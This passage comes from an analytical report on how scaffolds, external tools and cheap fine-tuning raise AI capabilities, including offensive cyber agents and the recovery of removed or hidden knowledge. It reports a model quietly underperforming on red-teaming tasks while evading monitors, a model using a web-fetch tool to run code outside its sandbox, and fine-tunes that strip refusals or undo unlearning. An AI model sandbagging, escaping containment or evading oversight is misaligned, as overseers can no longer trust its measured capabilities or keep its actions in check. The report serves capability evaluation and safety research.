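The scaffolds removed about half of each model's errors, but the stronger model gained less than half as much because it was already right three times in four and had fewer errors to remove. Nearly all of Gemini-3.5-flash's gain came from the one benchmark on which it had started at 0.49, which also had the questions that were easiest to turn into code. A small average gain can therefore come from a large improvement in a single weak skill, which is what matters in a weakest-link argument.

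### Which parts do the work

The Incalmo researchers found out which parts mattered by removing them. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead added parts one at a time. They first automated the practice that Hashimoto recommends. One agent attempted the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, and a second agent studied its failures, edited the scaffold and undid any edits that hadn't helped. Both ran on GPT-5.4. The starting scaffold had little more than a command line. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then added each new part to the starting scaffold by itself.

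| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the new instructions only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| With all four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory consisted of twelve lessons from earlier failures. The middleware, code that sits between the model and its tools, made the agent check its work before declaring a task finished. Both helped overall, as did the new tools. The instructions, 79 lines of general rules for good work, lowered the score when used alone. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to the rules requiring actions that only the other parts made possible.

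The three helpful parts added a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but all four parts together added only 7.3. On the hard tasks, the memory alone beat the complete scaffold by ten points. That gap amounts to three tasks, and the results come from a single round of development, so its exact size is unreliable. The scaffold was also developed on the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks used to test it. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in development, it raised the success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, although it used 12% fewer tokens. The instructions and lessons apparently helped the agent more with Terminal-Bench 2 than with programming in general.

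### Where scaffolds do harm

Lin and colleagues traced the lost ten points to repeated checking. The memory, middleware and instructions all prompted the agent to verify its work before finishing, so on long tasks it used up its limited steps repeating the same checks. Elaborate planning can also hurt performance. In *Soteria*, plans written in one piece were longer than sub-plans, and fewer of them passed the check.

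A scaffold can also lose information or add too much of it. A summary may leave out a detail that looks trivial when the agent finds it but becomes important many steps later. Singer and colleagues describe this weakness in earlier systems, and Incalmo keeps its findings in a database for this reason. In the household experiments in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, an agent that received complete records of past successes did worse than an agent with no memory, probably because most of each record was irrelevant to the stage it had reached.

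Scaffolds can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. The best scaffold in Qian and colleagues' study corrected 1,717 of GPT-5.4-mini's answers and spoiled 105 that had been correct. That is a large net gain for a weak model, but a strong model has more correct answers to lose. With Gemini-3.5-flash as the target, the average score fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly on benchmarks where the model had done well without a scaffold. An extra round of verification did not reliably help. The seven scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini that included one scored lower on average than the fifty that did not, though weaker builders may have been more likely to add it.

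Such damage is hard to foresee. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the agent that edited the scaffold had to predict the effects of each edit. It named about half of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11% of those they broke. Someone repairing one skill can often avoid this damage by using the scaffold only for the steps that need it. For testers, a low score with an elaborate scaffold is weak evidence of inability, because the model might have done better with a simpler scaffold.

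### Skills that models later acquired themselves

Newer models can do some things that earlier ones could do only with a special scaffold. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, it tested the model on simulated networks with Carnegie Mellon University, where most of Incalmo's developers work. CyberScoop reported that the new model consistently beat Sonnet 4, but the company still saw "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out whole attacks largely by itself.

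In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparison on the simulated Equifax network. With only a command line and standard security software, Sonnet 3.5 never found the computers it was supposed to examine and gave up, but it completed the exercise with Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 completed it without Incalmo in two of five attempts, because it recognised a well-known flaw and could write the necessary code itself. Anthropic concluded that the older model was capable of the strategy but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to recover when its first approach failed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, commented that models were improving at this faster than expected.

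On five of the nine networks in Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without the Incalmo toolkit. In June 2025, however, Anthropic had reported that models could complete multistage attacks with Incalmo that none of them could complete without it, and about seven months later the newer Sonnet 4.5 could complete one of these attacks with standard tools. Testing a model with a good scaffold may therefore show what the next model will be able to do without it, as well as what the current one can do with it.

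There are signs of the same shift outside security. When Lin and colleagues moved their finished scaffold to other models, it added 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started at 51.7%, but only 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting than the one used in development. They suggest that the stronger model was already working out much of what the scaffold provided on its own. Time limits complicate the comparison, since the model ran out of time more often when it reasoned slowly and carefully. The builders in Qian and colleagues' study also seem to have adjusted to the stronger target, because they wrote less fixed code for Gemini-3.5-flash and left more of the questions to the model.

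Scores on simulated attacks have kept rising. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one of which requires a chain of 32 steps. Scores rose steadily each time the computing power used in an attempt was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off, so a longer run is also a repair. The Decoder later reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both exercises, the longer of which would take human experts about 20 hours. A better scaffold or a longer run would also raise scores, so rising scores alone can't establish how much of the skill is now in the model. Measuring that requires a comparison like the one on the Equifax network, in which the old and new models face the same task with and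 without the toolkit.

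## What external tools and search supply

Incalmo's developers had to write its task agents, but most of the tools that models call, such as search engines, programming languages and scientific software, already existed because people use them. Connecting such a tool to a model usually takes far less work than building it did, so it can be a very easy repair. How much the tool helps depends on which part of the work it takes over and how well the model does the rest.

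### A tool call, step by step

Groundwater scientists use PHREEQC, a free program, to simulate the chemistry of water and the minerals in it. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use the program to answer 200 multiple-choice questions.

As with the shopkeeper's calculator, the model writes a request, and the scaffold runs the simulator and adds the output to the model's input. This request is harder to write because the model first has to prepare a file describing the water and the calculation. The model has three other tools, for writing, reading and listing files. When it has found the figure it needs, it writes its answer, A, B, C or D, in a final file. The scaffold ends the run after 24 steps, and a missing answer counts as wrong.

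The length of the output can be a problem, because one simulation may produce more than 800,000 characters. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two versions of the simulator tool. One returned the output, cut to 100,000 characters. The other returned a table of contents with line numbers, and the model had to request the lines it wanted.

Two developments have made it cheaper to attach a tool to a model. The first is the Model Context Protocol, a standard released in late 2024 that gives tools and agents a common way to connect. *AI for Biologists* (2026) compares it to USB, because once somebody has wrapped a program, database or specialised model as a tool, any compatible agent can use it. The second is that developers now routinely train their models to use tools, which used to be a separate expense. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson,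 Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this extra training took about 0.1% of the original training compute for Toolformer, an early model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On some benchmarks, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute.

### Replacing a skill

With a simulator or a code interpreter (a program that runs code the model writes), the model only has to set up a calculation, and the tool carries it out. The table shows how much difference this made in the groundwater test.

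| Model | No tool | No tool, written reasoning | Simulator, table of contents | Simulator, output itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

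Random guessing would score 25%, so the models could answer few of these questions on their own. Reasoning in writing before answering raised Sonnet 4.6's score by only six points, with 140 times as much text, while the simulator added another 41 points.

A tool adds much less when the model already has the skill. ArXivMath is a set of questions from recent mathematical research, each with a single final answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 answered 91.3% of 49 questions correctly without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of about one question.

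### Replacing knowledge

Search supplies facts that a model never learned or can't recall. Developers often measure its effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% by reasoning alone and 65.0% when it could also search the web, fetch pages and run code. Anthropic tested these tools together, so running code may account for some of the gain.

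Tools added more for models that started lower. In figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers in June, tools raised Claude Mythos 5's score by 5.5 points from 59.0%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 10.8 points from 41.4%.

The exam probably understates how much search can help, because its questions are meant to be hard to answer with a quick search. Anthropic also blocked websites that discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. Search should help much more when a public page contains the missing fact, and it may give the model material that a developer deliberately left out of the training data.

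A tool can also give a model abilities that the tool's name doesn't suggest. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for fetching any web address could run programs and make web requests from outside its closed test environment by sending its own code to public websites that execute code. Anthropic therefore restricted the tool to addresses already in the conversation. Anyone defending premise 3 with a list of the model's tools would have described this one only as a way to read web pages.

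### Replacing a sense

Models often read text better than pictures, so a tool that turns a picture into text can make up for weak vision. In 2025, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon games from the 1990s on a livestream. The games researcher Julian Togelius explained in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that the first difficulty for a language model is working out what the pixels mean.

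At one point Gemini looked far ahead of Claude at Pokémon, having taken about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. However, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* pointed out that both models read the screen poorly and that Gemini's scaffold gave it more help, with detailed text labels and a small text map. The scaffold's developer made the same point in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) and asked viewers not to treat the runs as a benchmark. Both the models and their tools differed, so the runs can't show how much the text helped.

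Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts such as wind roses and contour maps, allows a fairer comparison. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% when it could only look at the charts, and 86.2% when it could also crop the images and run code on them. Claude Opus 5 rose from 29.6% to 83.0%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 13 points to about three. These tools help the models magnify and measure parts of a chart, rather than describing it for them in words.

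The effect of replacing pictures with text is harder to isolate. On difficult questions about old US Treasury bulletins, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as text. Databricks, which created the test, reports 57.9% for Fable 5, the same underlying model, when it read them as images. Other differences between the two companies' set-ups may explain some of the gap. On a test of professional documents such as dosage tables and financial filings, Fable 5.1 scored about the same with cropping and code (85.1%) as without them (85.4%), presumably because it could already read the pages well enough.

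Poor vision was also a temporary weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with helper tools. The blogger qingze recalls in *I replicated the vision only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a navigation tool and text taken from the game's memory, but still needed about 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, well short of the end.

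### What is left for the model

Even with a perfect tool, a model has to recognise that it needs the tool, query it correctly and judge the output. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities by giving 14 models 1,078 chemistry tasks and 75 software tools. Every model did much better with the software, but the best, GLM-5.3, rose only from 0.239 to 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents often submitted invalid results after the software had run correctly.

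Some models may have used the tools too little. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which had the lowest score, made 6.6 tool calls per task, while most of the others made between 10 and 15. But frequent use did not guarantee a high score. GPT-oss-20b scored 0.306 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.540, though each made about 13 calls per task.

Strong models sometimes chose poor experiments. In one group of tasks, an agent had a limited number of experiments to find the conditions that gave a reaction its highest yield. For each experiment it chose, the software returned a result that chemists had already measured. On one common type of reaction, the same ingredient had the best average yield in most tasks, but the three best models overall started with other ingredients and rarely tried it. Ling-3.0-Flash, which came twelfth overall, scored highest on this kind of work.

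Agents also ignored good answers from tools. In one task, a tool reported that an agent's preferred candidate for an unknown molecule had the wrong formula. The agent still ranked it first and a candidate with the right formula second. Seven of the design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to report this, but agents proposed a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that no molecule could meet the requirements. In another task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised that it lacked a result it needed for a proper calculation, so it estimated that result and submitted a value twice the correct figure.

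### How a weak model wastes a good tool

Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worse on the groundwater questions with the simulator than without it when the tool returned only a table of contents. On 150 of the 200 questions, it used up its 24 steps without giving an answer. It got 47 of the other 50 right. Those may have been easier, but the low score mostly reflects unfinished runs. When the tool returned the output itself, the model's score doubled to 47%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also improved, by 9.5 and 7.5 points. A tester who had tried only the table of contents might have concluded that Gemini 3 Flash Preview couldn't use a simulator, but a small change to what the tool returned was enough to make it useful.

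Zhang and colleagues also counted the questions that the other five models got right without the simulator but wrong with it. With the table of contents, Sonnet 4.6 gained 104 correct answers and lost 10, while GPT-5.1 gained 62 and lost 32. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, so these numbers overstate how much the simulator hurt, but the difference between the two models is still large.

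Claude 3.7 Sonnet misused its navigation tool for a different reason. *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red* reports that it mixed up the squares of the screen. The tool could handle the walking, but the model still had to choose the destination by sight. The experimenter then let the models mark places on the map with permanent labels that appeared in both the text and the screenshot. This helped only marginally, although Claude did stop forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center.

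Strong models gained the most from the chemistry software. GLM-5.3 gained 0.306, twice as much as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, although all 14 models had started between 0.13 and 0.24. On Humanity's Last Exam and the chart test, the weaker models gained more. This is probably because chemistry software takes expertise to use, so its value depends on the model's other skills, as the product rule predicts. A search engine or a cropping tool is easier to use, and the strongest models have less to gain from it. But the models in those two comparisons were all close to the frontier, and a much weaker model might not benefit from even a simple tool. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that repairs often work only once a model is large enough. A tool that doesn't help one model may therefore still help that model's successor.

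### Tools that people could use themselves

If a tool supplies the skill a model lacks, the model seems to add little for a person who can use the same search engine or simulator. This objection matters because developers often judge the risk of misuse by "uplift", which Anthropic describes as help towards serious harm that people couldn't have got from other sources, such as search engines. The objection is often right for simple tools, such as when a chatbot looks up a train time for somebody who could have looked it up themselves.

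The argument for crediting the tool rather than the model is much weaker when the tool needs a skilled operator. Most people couldn't write an input file for the simulator PHREEQC, so the program alone would be of little use to them. Sonnet 4.6 could write the file but couldn't do the calculation itself, and scored at most 43% without the simulator. A beginner with both would have a system that scored 84%, because the model would write the file and the simulator would do the calculation. Even with search, the model may contribute most of the value. A person with a search engine would presumably score far below the 60.9% that Fable 5.1 reached on Humanity's Last Exam without search.

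In some work, the model can already replace the person who operates the tools. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, given protein-design software and no human help, matched or beat skilled human operators. It chose and ran the tools, recovered from failures, and produced strong candidates for drug design for nine of the 14 proteins it worked on. Anthropic's own experts used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Such a model mainly saves experts time, but it could also let beginners get results that would otherwise have required an expert.

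Because of this objection, testers who want to estimate how much a model adds to the risk of misuse need to compare people who have only the tool with people who have both the tool and the model. The result will differ between beginners and experts. For loss-of-control risk, there is no user whose abilities need subtracting, so the relevant score is that of the model and tool together.

A developer can also withhold a specialised tool from the public, but a capable model may be able to rebuild it. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested this with biological AI tools, including two for protein design and a closed-source one for molecule design. Coding agents worked without internet access and received training data, a limited description of the tool, and a fixed amount of time and computing power. The study concludes that developers may need to be more careful about what they publish, because agents could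 use it to recreate some of a tool's functions and so weaken restrictions on access. If agents can rebuild a tool, withholding it widens the safety margin only by the effort that rebuilding takes, which for an outsider would include finding the training data.

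## What a small fine-tune supplies

Every copy of a fine-tuned model has the new skill, whereas a model that gets a skill from a tool loses it without the tool. The computing power for a small fine-tune may cost less than a restaurant meal for two.

### Examples, rewards and adapters

Suppose a clinic wants a model to turn doctors' notes into letters that patients can understand. The staff collect 500 notes, each paired with a good letter. In supervised fine-tuning, a training program gives the model a note and the start of its letter, and compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token in the real letter. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the real token more likely. After a few passes through the 500 pairs, the model can write such letters without an example in its input.

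Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can work even if nobody knows how to do the task, as long as a program or person can recognise success. But the method can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the first success takes about 100 attempts to appear, but if only one in a million does, training may never get started. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters could already solve 10% of its training puzzles, so it had some successes to learn from, and it reached 30% in 251 steps.

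Either kind of training can adjust all the parameters or only a small add-on. The most common add-on is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. A LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 parameters. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the correction has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The 8 is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. Training needs extra memory for every parameter it adjusts, so a LoRA can be trained on much cheaper hardware. It saves less computing time, because each example still has to pass through the whole model.

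Fine-tuning takes little computing power, mainly because it uses so little text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a model was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it with three passes through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 30 million tokens, or three millionths of the original amount. Reinforcement learning takes more computing power per task because the model has to write out many attempts, but it too starts from a model that already has language, general knowledge and some ability to reason.

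### Revealing a skill and teaching one

A few hundred examples can't contain much new knowledge, so when fine-tuning on them produces a large improvement, it has probably brought out something the model had already learned. If one worked solution raises a model's score on hundreds of different programming problems, the solutions to those problems can't have come from the example.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French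 dictionary.

Teaching a model a new skill usually takes more data and training than drawing out one it already has, but the line between the two is gradual. *MiST* (2026) compared an ordinary base model with one that had been trained further on cybersecurity material. Reinforcement learning then worked better on the second model and changed it less, apparently because the rewarded behaviour was already partly there. Developers who leave dangerous material out of pretraining hope that attackers will need more data and training to add the missing skills, but AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that fine-tuning may undo this protection.

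The danger is the same whether the fine-tune revealed a hidden skill or taught a new one, but the difference affects how much training the repair takes and which premise is false. If the fine-tune revealed the skill, the model never lacked C and premise 2 was false. If it taught the skill, premise 2 was true and premise 3 was false.

### Skills hidden behind a password

Researchers usually can't tell whether a fine-tune has recovered all of a hidden skill, because they don't know how much there was. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this in 2024 by training models to hide skills. The models were trained to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming task, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, using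 the score with the password as the target.

Fine-tuning on one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

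The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many answers they received. Testing a model this way can therefore underestimate it if it is better than its examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.

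They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. One version ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the model produced 640 answers, a grader picked the best 64, and the model trained on those. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining the faults in code. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that gave almost no answers worth rewarding.

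If a few examples fail to unlock a skill, a developer could reasonably guess that these models lack it, but the same guess would be weaker for other models. The researchers had trained their models to do the hidden task especially well, which may have made the skill easier to unlock. When they trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

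### When only fine-tuning worked

The locks may also have been too weak. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that both prompting and further training easily unlock password-locked models, and argues that a method's success on a weak lock is little evidence of how it would do on a stronger one.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) had already tried a stronger lock, based on a technique called circuit breaking. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes, researchers make such a model by training a password-locked model further, so that its internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is missing. *The Elicitation Game* found that on multiple-choice questions, better prompts still recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering,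 which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. The paper also found that combining methods helped, and it recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

Testers who used only prompts would therefore have reported that this model couldn't program. A failed fine-tune doesn't prove inability either, because *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* later presented models with an extra stage of training that makes them harder to unlock by fine-tuning.

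A model may also withhold skills without anyone having designed it to. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. How well fine-tuning would recover skills withheld in this way is much less certain than the password experiments might suggest.

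### What eight GPU-hours bought

Greenblatt and colleagues had better models to supply examples. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with no outside help and only 8 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) used for AI. The GPU time cost less than $36 at the prices they used.

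Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and attempted capture-the-flag challenges. These are computer security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, so a program can check success automatically. The challenges came from a competition for secondary school students. The researchers set aside 54 for practice and 36 for the test, and tried five changes:

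- giving the agent more attempts at each challenge
- letting each attempt run for more steps
- having the model rewrite its instructions after every failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

The paper's main result is a performance improvement of more than 40% from 8 GPU-hours of compute. The baseline is the agent's average success rate on a single attempt, 0.58, so the improved rate is above about 0.81, or roughly eight more of the 36 challenges solved. Some of this gain comes from repeated attempts, because the improved figure counts a challenge as solved if *any* attempt succeeds, and the budget allowed up to 15 attempts with rewritten instructions.

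Rewriting the instructions helped most, so the 40% is not a fine-tuning result. The fine-tuning result is more modest but still surprising. The researchers trained the model on records of the 33 practice challenges the agent had solved in one run through the set. The fine-tuned model then did better than the original on the test challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. None of the training data came from a person or a stronger model, so the fine-tune presumably made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

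Collecting the successes took 1.7 GPU-hours, the fine-tune 4.3 and the final test 1.1, which cost about $32 altogether. That left enough budget for only about three attempts per challenge, which is partly why fine-tuning compared badly with rewriting instructions. The comparison might change against a real target that locks an account after a few failures, because an attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately.

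### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

OpenAI tested a much larger budget than eight GPU-hours before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined attackers who couldn't build such a model but had good engineers, could collect specialised data and could spend, say, a few million dollars on computing. The researchers then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

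The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little harm to its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data, some of which a novice would lack the expertise to assemble.

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, but part of the increase came from the model no longer refusing to answer, rather than from new skill. On one test, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. On another, which asks for the mistakes in laboratory instructions, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts, even though the researchers had created training data for that weakness. Having several copies of the model vote on the answers didn't help either.

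The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose parameters were not public. The fine-tuned model was one point ahead of o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and behind on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either field.

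In cybersecurity, the fine-tune added almost nothing. After the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, its score on the hardest challenges, which the researchers had held out of training, rose by an amount that could easily be due to chance. In simulated networks, neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 succeeded without hints. Other methods, including training on the successes of a stronger internal model, added no more than four points.

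Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It rarely used the browser, and browsing seldom helped. Most of its failures, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, had little to do with security. The model had already had extensive training as an agent, and a few hundred more puzzles didn't change its habits.

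This is good evidence that a determined and expensive attempt at fine-tuning can fail to supply a skill. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because the researchers used simple scaffolds. They acknowledge this and cite Incalmo, among other work, as evidence that better scaffolds can help. A better scaffold might fix poor time management and trouble with tools, so an attacker who combined fine-tuning with a better scaffold could perhaps have got further than OpenAI did.

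The comparison with o3 is also out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model High for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Open-weight models have also improved. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 before its parameters became public, it reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The previous month's best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Anyone who fine-tunes Kimi K3 starts with a much better agent than gpt-oss.

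*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls tests like OpenAI's a necessary step before an open-weight release. It argues that developers have to consider every version of a model that other people could make, not just the released one.

### Data and expertise

A model that has had less training for the task may gain more. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned the Qwen3 family of open-weight models to work as security agents. The table shows the percentage of challenges solved on the first attempt in three sets, the first of which is by far the easiest. The fine-tuned models' scores and the size of the training set (9,464 examples) come from *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025).

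| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench | All challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, original | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 64.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 23.2 |
| 14 billion, fine-tuned | 73.6 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| 32 billion, fine-tuned | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |

The fine-tune added 11.4 points to the largest model's score and made the smallest model about as good as an unmodified model four times its size. But even the best fine-tuned model failed more than four in five challenges in the two harder sets. *Cyber-Zero* concludes that the original model's strength remains a good predictor of success on difficult tasks.

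Training examples are often harder to get than computing power. OpenAI's training set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software, and Wallace and colleagues list the small size and patchy coverage of their data among the main limits of their test. An attacker with a few million dollars for GPUs would face the same shortage of examples.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training open models on a stronger model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the capability gap between them in a hazardous field. Such training doesn't necessarily require a large company. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, describe how an independent team of seven trained open-weight models to a leading level in cybersecurity, using about 164,000 recorded runs. That is about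 5,000 times as many as the 33 in the Princeton-led study by Wei and colleagues, so the fine-tune was not small even though the team was.

### Transfer and damage

Fine-tuning may improve a model's performance on the tasks it was trained on and little else. The password-locked models recovered hidden skills across subjects when the examples came from one of the locked subjects, but examples from outside those subjects did little. Training on OpenAI's puzzles likewise didn't improve the model's general conduct as an agent. A project with several weak steps may therefore need a separate set of examples for each.

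However, fine-tuning sometimes transfers well to other tasks. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a small security model's scores by 5.8 and 9.7 points on two security tests, and by 45.1 points on HotpotQA, a general test that requires combining facts from several documents. Security training is unlikely to teach general knowledge, so the model probably learned to make better use of what it already knew.

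The same model scored 2.4 points lower on a test of security knowledge, a small loss. Training for too long can do more damage. In the study by Wei and colleagues, a model trained for ten passes instead of five became better at solving the practice challenges on a single attempt. But its attempts had become more alike, so it was less likely to solve a challenge at least once in many tries. Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less coherent, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports for LoRA on some datasets.

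This damage matters a good deal to a company that wants one product to do everything, but less to someone repairing a single step. A LoRA is a small separate file, so a scaffold can switch it on for that step and off for the rest.

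## What it costs to restore knowledge left out on purpose

When a model improves after fine-tuning, researchers often can't tell whether the training taught it something new or revealed what it already knew. They can largely settle the question by creating the gap in knowledge themselves. They train two models in the same way, except that one never sees material on a chosen subject, and then measure how much further training that model needs to match the other. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the weakest-link argument, because premise 2 should be true by design and the researchers can measure how much training it takes to make premise 3 false.

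### Unlearning

Developers can try to remove chosen knowledge, such as a customer's home address, from a finished model by training it further, which is called unlearning. They can also delete the material from the training data so that the model never learns it, which is called data filtering. Unlearning takes much less compute because it doesn't require training a new model.

Unlearning also takes very little effort to undo. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge that has both peaceful and dangerous uses from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%. Specially written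 prompts raised the scores to at most 39%.

Che and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for at most 16 steps (adjustments of the parameters) on at most 128 examples. All the methods that had left the model's general abilities intact lost more than 30 points of protection. With six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. Only one method withstood the attacks, with a score of 36% after the most effective one, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

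The fine-tuning used so few examples that it must have revealed knowledge still in the model, so premise 2 was false even though the test scores had supported it.

### Deep Ignorance

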